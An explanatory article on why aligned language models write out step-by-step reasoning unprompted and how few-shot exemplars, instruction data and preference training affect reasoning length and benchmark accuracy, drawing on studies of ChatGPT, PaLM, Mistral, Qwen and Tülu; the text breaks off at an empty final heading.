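# Why aligned language models write out long reasoning by default, and how few-shot exemplars change its length and accuracy

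## Prompts, exemplars and how reasoning length is measured

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its final answer. Chat assistants often write one by default, even when a user enters a word problem and asks only for the answer. This makes replies slower and more expensive, but a model that writes out its steps often gets more test questions right than the same model answering immediately.

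Solved examples in the prompt usually make the model's reasoning shorter, and scores usually rise too. Researchers disagree about why scores rise. The examples may help the model reason better, or they may only lead it to state its answer in a form that a grading program can read.

### Tokens, base models and aligned models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

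A base model has learned only this prediction task, from very large collections of text, so it continues documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, was given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, stray dates and other web page fragments. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

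Part of that further training is instruction tuning, in which developers train a base model on tasks phrased as instructions and paired with good responses. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on more than 60 datasets. With no solved examples in the prompt, the tuned model beat OpenAI's larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Training on human preferences usually comes next. People compare replies to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict which reply people prefer. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, to shift the language model toward replies that the second model rates highly. Developers often use an AI judge in place of some of the people. An aligned model is one that has gone through this kind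 of training and answers as an assistant.

### One question, four prompts

A prompt is the text a model receives. An exemplar is a solved example placed before the real question in the prompt. Researchers also call an exemplar a "shot", so a few-shot prompt has a handful of them and a zero-shot prompt has none. The table shows four ways of asking an aligned model the same invented question, with a typical reply to each.

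| Prompt | Text the model receives | Typical reply |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only | A shop has 40 pens. It sells 15 and then buys 3 boxes of 10. How many pens does it have now? | The shop starts with 40 pens. After selling 15, it has 40 − 15 = 25 pens left. The 3 boxes hold 3 × 10 = 30 pens. Since 25 + 30 = 55, the shop now has 55 pens. |
| Zero-shot CoT | A shop has 40 pens. It sells 15 and then buys 3 boxes of 10. How many pens does it have now? Let's think step by step. | Step 1: take away the pens sold, 40 − 15 = 25. Step 2: work out the pens bought, 3 × 10 = 30. Step 3: add them, 25 + 30 = 55. The shop has 55 pens. |
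| Answer-only few-shot | A bus carries 12 people. 5 get off and 8 get on. How many people are on the bus? The answer is 15. A shop has 40 pens. It sells 15 and then buys 3 boxes of 10. How many pens does it have now? | The answer is 55. |
| Few-shot CoT | A bus carries 12 people. 5 get off and 8 get on. How many people are on the bus? 12 − 5 = 7. 7 + 8 = 15. The answer is 15. A shop has 40 pens. It sells 15 and then buys 3 boxes of 10. How many pens does it have now? | 40 − 15 = 25. 3 × 10 = 30. 25 + 30 = 55. The answer is 55. |

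Real few-shot prompts contain more exemplars, often three to eight, and usually label the parts, most commonly with Q for the question and A for the answer. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that the formatting of exemplars, which includes these labels, affects performance.

The question-only prompt contains no instructions on how to reason or how long the reply should be, so the reply is the model's default output. An aligned model's reply tends to look much like its reply to "Let's think step by step". A base model might instead write a second question about pens, as if completing a worksheet.

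The answer-only reply is the shortest and the most likely to be wrong. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and here it must produce 55 without writing any intermediate results. If it writes 25 and 30 first, it can use them when it predicts the next tokens, and only an easy addition remains.

### Counting tokens and marking answers

Researchers usually measure the length of reasoning by counting output tokens, the tokens a model generates, and averaging over all the questions in a test. This count is crude because it includes restated questions, headings and closing pleasantries as well as reasoning. Different model families also split text into tokens differently, so comparing one model under two prompts is more reliable than comparing two models.

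Output tokens cost more than input tokens because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to generate a reply one token at a time, with a fresh run for each. A long reply therefore occupies expensive hardware for longer than an equally long prompt, and companies that sell access to models generally charge several times as much per output token. Exemplars add input tokens to every question, but they can still save money if they shorten the replies enough.

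The leading models of 2026 are reasoning models, which write a long, separate passage of thinking before the answer. They learned to do this through reinforcement learning or by training on the outputs of a model that had been trained that way. Lambert dates their rise to late 2024 and early 2025, and notes that they no longer need to be told to think step by step.

Four collections of test questions, or benchmarks, recur in the experiments:

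- GSM8K comes from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, and holds 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps.
- MATH, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, assembled, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions.
- BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) consists of 23 varied reasoning tasks on which, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts, no model had beaten the average human rater when its creators selected them; the best models had passed 90% by the time of Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*.
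- MMLU, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

MMLU's original procedure did not let the model write out its reasoning. The prompt ended with "Answer:", and the researchers took whichever letter from A to D the model rated most probable as the next token. Researchers testing aligned models now more often let the model write freely and then search the reply for its answer, which is called answer extraction.

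That search can mark a correct reply wrong. A program that takes the first number in the reply as the answer marks "The answer is 55" correct, but from the question-only reply in the table it picks out 40, the number of pens the shop started with. Taking the last number is safer, but it fails if a reply ends by saying that the shop has 55 pens, 15 more than before. Under MATH's stricter rule, the program reads only the contents of \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a frame around the final answer, so it can miss a correct answer outside the box. Lambert warns that scores can fall sharply when the test's format does not match the way a model writes. Such errors are more likely with long free-form replies than with short ones in a fixed format, so a prompt that changes the length of replies may change the score without changing how many problems the model can solve.

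### When reasoning needed a prompt

In 2021 it was not clear that written steps helped. Hendrycks and colleagues found that their models did worse on MATH when they generated a solution before the answer than when they answered immediately. Cobbe and colleagues found the opposite on GSM8K. Their 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained on human-written solutions, but only 5.2% when trained to give just the final answer. The difficulty of the problems may explain the difference. Models in the MATH study solved only 3.0% to 6.9% of problems, and writing out steps doesn't help a model reach the right answer if most of the steps are wrong.

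Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then obtained useful reasoning without any training. They wrote eight exemplars by hand, each containing a question, a few sentences of working and an answer, and placed them before each test question. The baseline, answer-only few-shot prompting, left out the working. On GSM8K, including the working raised accuracy from 15.6% to 46.9% for a version of GPT-3 and from 17.9% to 56.9% for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Small models got worse, with a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model falling from 4.0% to 2.4%. The researchers saw that small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning.

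They also tested whether something simpler than reasoning could explain the gain. They used LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K with answer-only exemplars and 14.3% with reasoning. When the exemplars showed a row of dots in place of the working, which gave the model extra tokens but no reasoning, it scored 6.4%. It scored 6.1% when the exemplars put the reasoning after the answer and 5.4% when they had only an equation. For these models, at least, extra tokens helped only when they spelled out the working in words before the answer.

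A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the exemplars in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then sent the whole text back with a second prompt for the final answer. This raised an instruction-tuned GPT-3's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic problems that need several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight exemplars with reasoning still did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%, while eight answer-only exemplars reached 33.8% and 15.6%.

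The 17.7% baseline came from a prompt that ended with "The answer (arabic numerals) is", which pushes a model to produce a number straight away. The comparison therefore shows how much reasoning helped, but not what the model would have written given only the question. Wording also mattered a good deal. Accuracy was 57.5% with "Let's think" alone and 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel.", about the same as the baseline. Kojima and colleagues also noticed a problem with longer answers that later work returns to. With the full step-by-step sentence, the model sometimes reached the right answer, kept writing, and changed it to a wrong one.

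Wei and colleagues concluded from their results that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Choosing prompts, settings or training to bring out a model's abilities is now called elicitation. In 2022, eliciting reasoning meant adding something to the prompt, but by 2023 ChatGPT was writing worked solutions without being asked to.

### What an exemplar carries

The bus exemplar with working shows a method (handling the changes one at a time), an answer format ("The answer is" followed by a number) and a length to imitate (two short equations). Moving from a question-only prompt to few-shot CoT changes all three at once, so a higher score could come from any of them. Much of the later experimental work tries to separate their effects.

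Some early results suggest that the method shown in exemplars matters less than one might expect. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the answers in exemplars with either random choices from the task's possible answers or random English words. For models that predict the answer directly from the question, the random words lowered performance by 5 to 16 percentage points more than the random choices did, so exemplars help partly by showing what kind of answer is expected. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) found that the validity of the reasoning in exemplars made only a small difference. The relevance of the steps to the question and a sensible order mattered much more. Recent models may depend on exemplars even less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) added noise to the exemplars given to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and in most settings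 found no significant loss of accuracy on GSM8K or MATH.

Kojima and colleagues tested exemplars from the wrong subject by placing multiple-choice common-sense questions, with reasoning, ahead of mathematics problems. On AQUA-RAT, a multiple-choice algebra test, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 31.9%, compared with 39.0% with algebra exemplars. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, it rose from 17.7% to 27.0%, compared with 88.2% with arithmetic exemplars. They interpreted this as evidence that models take mainly the format from exemplars. The results support this less strongly than they seem to, because the two gains are almost equal in percentage points. They differ only when measured against the gain from proper exemplars, of which they were more than half on AQUA-RAT, where the format matched, and about an eighth on MultiArith, where it did not. The rest of the gain on MultiArith must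 come from something that arithmetic exemplars supply and common-sense ones lack, which could be the method, the numerical format or both.

An early study by Wei and colleagues also tested the effect of exemplar length. One annotator rewrote the eight exemplars more concisely, condensing several short sentences of working into one or two. LaMDA's score on GSM8K fell from 14.3% with the original exemplars to 11.1% with the concise ones, still well above its 6.5% without reasoning. On three easier sets of word problems, the concise exemplars produced scores one to two points higher than the originals.

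## ChatGPT in 2023: worked solutions without being asked

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within three months, researchers who wanted only a final answer had to forbid explanations. Shakarian, Koyyalamudi and colleagues (2023), in *An Independent Evaluation of ChatGPT on Mathematical Word Problems (MWP)*, gave it 1,000 algebra problems from the DRAW-1K collection, adding several sentences to each that banned any working or extra text. With the ban, ChatGPT failed to give a single correct value on 84% of the problems, in both January and February 2023. When they dropped the ban, it showed its working and the failure rate fell to 20%. Many of the problems ask for more than one value, and the share on which ChatGPT got every value right rose from 13% to 51%.

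That experiment compared ChatGPT's default output with its output when it was forbidden to show its working. It did not test an instruction to reason, so it could not show whether one would have helped further. In April 2023, Chen, Chen and colleagues compared the default with such an instruction in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*

### Three ways of asking

They used the same twelve test sets as Kojima and colleagues and put the questions to ChatGPT in three ways:

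- **Answer at once:** The prompt was the question followed by trigger words such as "the answer (Arabic numerals) is", and ChatGPT's reply counted as its answer.
- **Question only:** ChatGPT first replied to the bare question, and a second query then asked for the final answer, as Kojima and colleagues had done.
- **CoT instruction:** The procedure was the same as for question only, except that "Let's think step by step" followed the question in the first query.

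In one example, a boxer throws 25 punches a minute in a fight of five three-minute rounds. Given only the question, ChatGPT worked out 75 punches a round and 375 for the fight. The second query sent this text back with the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and ChatGPT replied "375". This second step gives the grading program a short answer to read, however long the first reply was. It also makes the last two conditions easy to compare, since they differ by a single sentence.

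The table shows ChatGPT's accuracy in percent.

| Test set | Task | Answer at once | Question only | CoT instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 44.0 | 75.8 | 74.4 |
| MultiArith | Arithmetic in several steps | 79.0 | 91.8 | 96.0 |
| AQUA-RAT | Multiple-choice algebra | 31.1 | 53.5 | 53.9 |
| SVAMP | Elementary word problems | 76.7 | 81.1 | 78.1 |
| AddSub | Addition and subtraction problems | 86.3 | 87.3 | 81.8 |
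| SingleEq | Word problems with one equation | 87.8 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple-choice common sense | 74.0 | 73.2 | 68.3 |
| StrategyQA | Yes/no questions that combine several facts | 63.1 | 55.5 | 55.9 |
| Date Understanding | Working out a date from a description | 46.1 | 68.0 | 70.7 |
| Last letters | Joining the last letters of several words | 1.0 | 2.6 | 70.4 |
| Coin flip | Whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it | 31.4 | 20.0 | 34.0 |
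| Shuffled objects | Who holds which object after several swaps | 30.7 | 27.7 | 58.9 |

On GSM8K, ChatGPT's accuracy rose almost 32 points when it could reply freely, and the CoT instruction did not raise it further. The instruction lowered accuracy on four of the six arithmetic sets, and Chen and colleagues suggested that it might distract the model from reasoning it would have done anyway.

For arithmetic, the instruction had become redundant but probably not harmful, since the evidence that it lowered accuracy is weak. The drop on GSM8K is 19 questions out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. The largest drop, on AddSub, is 22 questions out of 395, while on MultiArith the instruction gained 25 out of 600. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) ran the same comparison on a June 2023 version of ChatGPT, and the effect changed direction on three of the six arithmetic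 sets. There, the instruction raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.0% to 79.6% and lowered it on MultiArith from 97.3% to 95.0%. Averaged over the six sets, the instruction lowered accuracy by about one point in the first study and a tenth of a point in the second.

The 44.0% accuracy for answering at once may be too high. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, used a similar prompt and got only 23.8% on GSM8K. Trigger words push a model that only continues text to give a number immediately, but a chat model receives them as the end of a user's message and can still begin its reply with a worked solution. If ChatGPT sometimes did this, the true gap between answering at once and replying freely is wider than 32 points. Reply lengths would show whether it did, but Chen and colleagues reported no token counts.

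### Where ChatGPT stayed terse

The last-letter task gave the opposite result. ChatGPT scored 2.6% from the question alone and 70.4% with the CoT instruction, so it did not write out steps by default on every task that needed them. *Code Prompting* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) includes some of its replies to a similar test. Asked to join the last letters of "fully, drug, gut, agreement", ChatGPT replied "lygdnt". With the instruction, it listed the last letter of each word and correctly answered "ygtt". Its accuracy on lists of four words was 7.4% without the instruction and 71.0% with it. On lists of twelve words, it was below 3% either way.

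ChatGPT was just as brief on questions about shuffled objects. In an example from Chen and colleagues, three people swap coloured balls, and ChatGPT has to say which ball Bob ends up with. It answered brown without showing any working. With the instruction, it followed the balls through each swap and correctly answered red.

*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* also recorded whether ChatGPT wrote a chain of thought without being asked on each test set, which is more direct evidence of what the model writes than accuracy is. Not counting replies with only slight reasoning, ChatGPT did so on all the arithmetic sets, both common-sense sets and Date Understanding, but not on last letters, coin flips or shuffled objects. The paper gives only a yes or no for each set, so we can't tell how often ChatGPT did this within a set.

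These observations don't fit Chen and colleagues' division between arithmetic and all other tasks. In their own results for Date Understanding, as for arithmetic, ChatGPT scored much higher when it could reply freely, and the instruction added little more. On the common-sense sets, ChatGPT wrote out reasoning, but in the April results it scored highest when it had to answer at once. A model may therefore explain itself by default even on questions where explaining doesn't help.

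### Coin flips and the grading problem

The coin-flip scores are hard to interpret. The answer is always yes or no, so guessing should give about 50%, but ChatGPT scored between 20% and 34% in all three conditions. Scores that far below chance suggest that many replies were neither yes nor no.

The replies that Hu and colleagues published support this. In one question, two people flip the coin and a third does not. ChatGPT objected that nobody knew how the flips had turned out, and its extracted answer was "unknown", which counted as wrong. It had taken "flip" to mean toss, although the question defined it as "reverse". Qin and colleagues saw something similar on a reading test, where ChatGPT sometimes replied "It is unclear" after being told to answer yes or no.

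The wording of the extraction prompt can also change the score. Kojima and colleagues had tested an instruction-tuned GPT-3 on coin-flip questions without asking it to reason. It scored 12.8% when the prompt ended with a phrase asking for "Yes or No", and 53.8% when it ended with just "The answer is".

With the CoT instruction, ChatGPT's coin-flip accuracy was 34.0% in the April study, 65.8% for Qin and colleagues, 71.8% on four-flip questions for Hu and colleagues, and 98.8% in the role-play experiments. Because accuracy varied so widely for nominally the same model and instruction, the April coin-flip scores are weak evidence about reasoning. The results for last letters and shuffled objects are much better evidence that ChatGPT's habit of writing out solutions unasked depended on the task.

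Some of the spread may come from changes to ChatGPT itself. Chen and colleagues did not say which version they tested, and OpenAI was updating its models during 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by a separate team (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), tested the March and June versions of two models on whether numbers were prime, with an instruction to think step by step. In March, GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT, tended to write "No" before reasoning, so its answer could be wrong even when its reasoning was right. By June it usually reasoned first, and its accuracy had risen from 49.6% to 76.2%. Over the same period, GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%.

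### A memorised instruction or a learned habit

Chen and colleagues thought ChatGPT had memorised the CoT instruction. On their account, its instruction tuning had included arithmetic questions paired with a request to think step by step. When it was later given the same or a similar question, it behaved as if the request were there.

They argued that if the CoT instruction makes no difference on a test set, that set was probably in the training data, so an outsider could find out what a company had trained on just by querying its model. They called this a dataset inference attack. Using it, they judged that ChatGPT had been trained on most of the arithmetic sets and on CommonsenseQA with the CoT instruction, but not on the other sets.

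A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT may have learned to write worked solutions from seeing many maths questions answered that way. This requires no memorised instruction, and the test questions need not have been in the training data. Both explanations predict the GSM8K result. On unfamiliar kinds of maths question, though, ChatGPT should still write out its working if it learned a general habit, but not if it memorised an instruction paired with particular questions. This difference shrinks if "similar" questions can also trigger the memorised instruction.

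Several of the April results count against memorisation, or at least against using it to identify training data:

- Date Understanding was supposedly not among the sets ChatGPT had trained on with the instruction, yet it shows the same pattern as arithmetic.
- The instruction lowered ChatGPT's score on CommonsenseQA from 73.2% to 68.3%, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign of training on that set. But it also lowered the score of the older GPT-3 model, from 68.8% to 64.6%, and they assumed that this model had not memorised the instruction.
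- The test gives two verdicts on GSM8K. The instruction adds nothing to the question-only score, which suggests that GSM8K was in the training data. It adds 30 points to the answer-at-once score, a comparison they also used, and by that measure GSM8K was not.

Their comparison with GPT-3 has another flaw. They argued that instruction tuning was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so the likely cause of the habit. But their GPT-3 scores match those that Kojima and colleagues reported for text-davinci-002, which was also instruction-tuned. So instruction tuning in general can't explain the difference, though the particular examples used to tune ChatGPT, or its training on human preferences, still might.

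There is better evidence that ChatGPT was trained on worked solutions to problems like these. Chen and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI had acknowledged using data from the GSM8K and MATH training sets for GPT-4. ChatGPT's reply about the boxer is more direct evidence. It includes "<<25*3=75>>", a notation that GSM8K's solutions use to mark calculations, and puts the final answer in \boxed{}, as MATH's solutions do. A model would be unlikely to combine these conventions unless it had been trained on text that used them. ChatGPT may have learned the form of its answers from such text, but this is not evidence of a memorised instruction, and it fits the simpler explanation at least as well.

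Later papers tend to explain the habit more simply. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) attributes the default reasoning of ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 3.1 to the amount of chain of thought in their later training, and *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) points to training data with many step-by-step examples. Both offer this as background without testing it. Chen and colleagues couldn't test their own explanation directly either, because OpenAI had not released ChatGPT's training data. They called for more rigorous work to confirm the explanation.

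### The terse reply from text-davinci-003

The opening illustration in the April paper shows three OpenAI models answering a puzzle about a tower of 32 blocks, of which 4 are blue, twice as many are yellow and the rest are red. ChatGPT set up an equation and found that 20 were red. The other two models, text-davinci-002 and its successor text-davinci-003, each replied with one short sentence and no working, one answering 8 and the other 16.

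Since text-davinci-003 was also instruction-tuned, its reply suggests that instruction tuning does not always produce the habit. But this is only one reply, to a question the researchers chose to illustrate their point. They did not run text-davinci-003 on the twelve test sets, so their results don't show how often it answered this way. Qin and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, where it scored 12.6% when answering at once and 59.5% with the CoT instruction. They did not try the question alone, so those scores don't show how it answers by default.

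Qin and colleagues did measure the length of the two models' replies on conversation summarisation, a task that involved no mathematics. ChatGPT's summaries averaged 36.6 words and text-davinci-003's 23.3, against 20.0 for the reference summaries. They suspected that ChatGPT wrote longer summaries because of its training on human feedback.

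## What in training produces the habit

Researchers don't have access to ChatGPT's training data, so they have to look for the cause of the habit in other models. Four kinds of training could produce it: predicting text, imitating example responses, reinforcement learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning from correct answers.

Aligned models most likely learn to reason before answering by imitating worked solutions. Base models can write out reasoning but rarely start with it, and developers then train them on hundreds of thousands of worked solutions. Preference rewards explain long replies in general better than they explain reasoning. Rewards for correct answers came into wide use later, and they have lengthened reasoning in some models but not in others. The evidence for imitation is circumstantial, because none of the studies below tested whether the habit disappears when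 the worked solutions are removed from training.

### Reasoning paths in base models

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, asked whether a base model can reason when nothing in the prompt shows or requests it. They gave models a question followed by "A:" and changed only how the software picks tokens. The usual method in tests, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token every time. Their method, CoT-decoding, works like this:

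1. The model rates every possible first token of its reply, and the software keeps the ten most probable.
2. Starting from each of the ten, the model continues greedily to the end, which gives ten different replies.
3. The software finds the final answer in each reply and calculates how confident the model was in it.
4. It returns the reply whose answer has the highest confidence.

Wang and Zhou's conference slides show five such replies from the base version of PaLM-2 Large, a Google model. In the question, the speaker has 3 apples and their father has 2 more than they do, and the model has to give the total.

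| Rank of first token | First token | How the reply continues | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Gives the number of apples and stops | 5 (wrong) |
| 2 | I | Works out that the father has 5, then adds 3 + 5 | 8 (right) |
| 3 | We | States a total without working | 5 (wrong) |
| 4 | You | Works out that the father has 5, then adds 3 + 5 | 8 (right) |
| 5 | The | States the answer without working | 5 (wrong) |

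Greedy decoding produces only the first of these, so the model would seem unable to solve the problem on an ordinary test, even though a correct solution follows the second most probable token.

The confidence measure compares the model's two leading candidates at each token of the final answer:

Δ = (1/n) × Σ (p₁ − p₂)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most probable and second most probable token at each position. A confidence near 1 means that the model gave almost all the probability to one token at each position. On a GSM8K question about the price of 16 glasses, the greedy reply gave $60 with a confidence of 0.029. The reply that began with the tenth-ranked token worked through the discount and reached the correct answer, $64, with a confidence of 0.994. Wang and Zhou checked the first 100 GSM8K questions by hand and found that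 the reply with the highest confidence, out of ten, contained a chain of thought for 88% of them.

Choosing replies by confidence raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy on those 100 questions from 44% to 72%, while choosing the reply with the highest overall probability lowered it from 44% to 37%. The model could therefore produce the reasoning, but did not assign it the highest probability. Ordinary random sampling did not find it reliably either. Mistral-7B, a base model, scored 9.9% on GSM8K with greedy decoding, 12.9% when the most common answer from ten random samples was used, and 25.1% with CoT-decoding. Wang and Zhou attribute the weak sampling result to the first token, which usually began a direct answer even when it was sampled at random.

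### How much instruction tuning adds

They also ran the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B. The table shows accuracy in percent. In the year parity test, the model must say whether a celebrity was born in an odd or even year.

| Test set | Base, greedy | Base, CoT-decoding | Tuned, greedy | Tuned, CoT-decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.9 | 25.1 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
| MultiArith | 14.3 | 45.7 | 37.8 | 66.5 |
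| Year parity | 35.0 | 66.0 | 62.2 | 73.5 |

With greedy decoding, tuning raised accuracy on GSM8K by 21 points. CoT-decoding raised the base model's accuracy by 15 points without any training, and on the other two tests it raised the base model above the tuned model's greedy-decoding accuracy. The result was similar for PaLM-2 Large on GSM8K, where CoT-decoding raised the base model from 34.8% to 63.2%, compared with 67.8% for the tuned model. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the base model to 75.1%, above the tuned model without that instruction. Much of the gain from tuning on these tests therefore came from making the model more likely to start reasoning, since the base model already had most of the ability.

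The comparison somewhat favours the base models, because CoT-decoding generates ten replies and greedy decoding only one. But the extra attempts alone don't explain the gain, since random sampling with ten attempts added only three points for Mistral-7B. Wang and Zhou also found examples in which the tuned model still tried to answer directly, which is why CoT-decoding improved its scores too.

CoT-decoding uncovered reasoning in base models only on fairly simple or familiar tasks. On coin-flip questions, it raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. Correct reasoning paths appeared when a solution took one or two steps but were scarce at three or more. Wang and Zhou connect this to how often similar problems occur in the pretraining text. ChatGPT gave terse answers to the same sort of artificial puzzle in 2023, so pretraining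 may partly explain why its habit of writing out reasoning varied by task. But instruction data probably also contain few coin-flip puzzles, so we can't tell from this pattern which stage of training was responsible.

### Base models that behave like assistants

Some newer base models need neither special decoding nor an instruction. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 questions from the MATH training set without a chat template, the fixed text that developers normally put around a user's message to mark it as part of a conversation. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each reply answered the question or continued the text.

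The three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family answered every question. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 685 billion parameters, answered least often. It and the Llama model did much better with a template describing an assistant that thinks before it answers.

The Qwen models also scored best when given only the question. The next table gives two of these models' average accuracy over five mathematics tests and their accuracy on MATH500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, both in percent.

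| Prompt | 1.5B model, average | 1.5B model, MATH500 | 7B model, average | 7B model, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 33.1 | 61.8 | 38.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen's template, which asks for step-by-step reasoning | 24.2 | 33.0 | 26.5 | 50.6 |
| Four exemplars | 19.7 | 50.4 | 23.8 | 61.6 |

Liu and colleagues did not count how many replies contained worked steps. But a base model of this size would have great difficulty reaching 69% on competition problems without them, so the scores strongly suggest that the model was writing out worked solutions by default.

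Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining was unusual because its developers included question-and-answer pairs from chat data. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that the model was trained on each question and its answer as one continuous text, and so learned to follow questions with answers. If they are right, the Qwen result is evidence that the habit comes from imitation rather than from pretraining alone, since the developers had only moved the example solutions to an earlier stage.

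Such examples can also enter pretraining by accident. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's first widely used reasoning model, describes the pretraining text of DeepSeek-V3-Base as ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the collection as a whole was rich in mathematics and code. DeepSeek-V3-Base still seldom answered a bare question, so this text was not enough to turn it into an assistant. But recent base models can pick up an assistant's manner from the web, which makes comparisons between "base" and "aligned" models less clear-cut than they were in 2022.

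### Worked solutions in the instruction data

CoT-decoding shows that a base model does not assign a high probability to first tokens that lead into reasoning. Instruction tuning can raise that probability, because it makes every token in the example responses more likely, including the first. A model trained on maths questions followed by worked solutions therefore learns to begin its own replies in the same way.

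Published recipes show how many such examples developers use. *Tulu 3* (2024) documents the training of the open model from Lambert's example about the president in 2006. Its instruction data contain 939,344 prompts, and five collections of maths problems supply 334,252 of them, or 36%:

| Collection | Prompts used for instruction tuning |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 Persona MATH | 149,960 |
| NuminaMath-TIR | 64,312 |
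| OpenMathInstruct 2 | 50,000 |
| Tülu 3 Persona GSM | 49,980 |
| Tülu 3 Persona Algebra | 20,000 |

The developers created the three "Persona" collections themselves by asking a language model to invent problems from the viewpoint of different fictional people. For the hard problems, they told the model that wrote the solutions to proceed step by step. Another 142,275 prompts concern programming.

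Meta describes a recipe with a similar emphasis, but in less detail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 21.19% of the instruction data for general helpfulness under "Reasoning and tools". That category also includes the use of tools such as search engines, so the figure doesn't give the share of worked solutions.

Reasoning models learn from much longer examples. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained R1 on 804,745 examples. The 395,285 maths examples averaged 6,094 tokens each. An earlier version of the model had written most of the reasoning examples, and DeepSeek kept only those with correct answers.

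For some requests outside mathematics and programming, they also had a model write a chain of thought before the response, but they left it out for greetings such as "hello". They included reasoning even for very simple sums. To produce those training examples, they showed a model a sample response to "How much is 5+4?" with a short passage of thinking, a solution in two numbered steps, and the answer in a box. They said the aim was to keep the responses concise. A model trained on such examples would probably learn to explain simple arithmetic to people who had asked only for a number.

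Imitating such examples would explain both ChatGPT's worked arithmetic and its terse replies to less common puzzles. A direct test would be to train two copies of one base model on the same questions, one with worked solutions and the other with bare answers. The published recipes don't include that comparison. The Mistral-7B results come closest, but that model's instruction tuning changed many things at once.

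### Preference rewards and length

Preference training uses a reward model to predict which replies people prefer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the improvement at this stage comes from longer replies. They further trained instruction-tuned Llama-7B models on three sets of preferences: human judgments of answers to open questions (WebGPT), votes on technical questions on Stack Exchange (Stack), and automatically generated preferences for conversations (RLCD).

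To separate the effect of length from other effects, they grouped replies from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared rewards within each group. Any gain within a group could not come from length, so the rest of the overall gain came from the shift toward longer replies.

| Setting | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Share of reward gain due to length |
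|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 98% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 47% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 73% |

The lower share for Stack may reflect a lack of room to grow, since those replies were already near the maximum length.

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded replies only for being close to a target length, which was longer than the model's usual replies. AI annotators preferred the replies trained for length to the original model's 56%, 59% and 64% of the time in the three settings. Replies trained with the real reward model won 58%, 58% and 63% of the time. The annotators may favour long replies, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight replies from the original model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those replies were longer than the ones from the model trained for length. Singhal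 and colleagues suggest that training for length also made the replies more descriptive, because a penalty kept the model from filling the space with repetition.

The people and procedures that produced the preference data chose the longer reply only somewhat more often than the shorter one, in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. The reward models exaggerated this tendency, with correlations between length and reward of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Reward models seem to learn a preference for length easily when the real reasons for a preference are hard to detect in the data.

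### What length corrections changed

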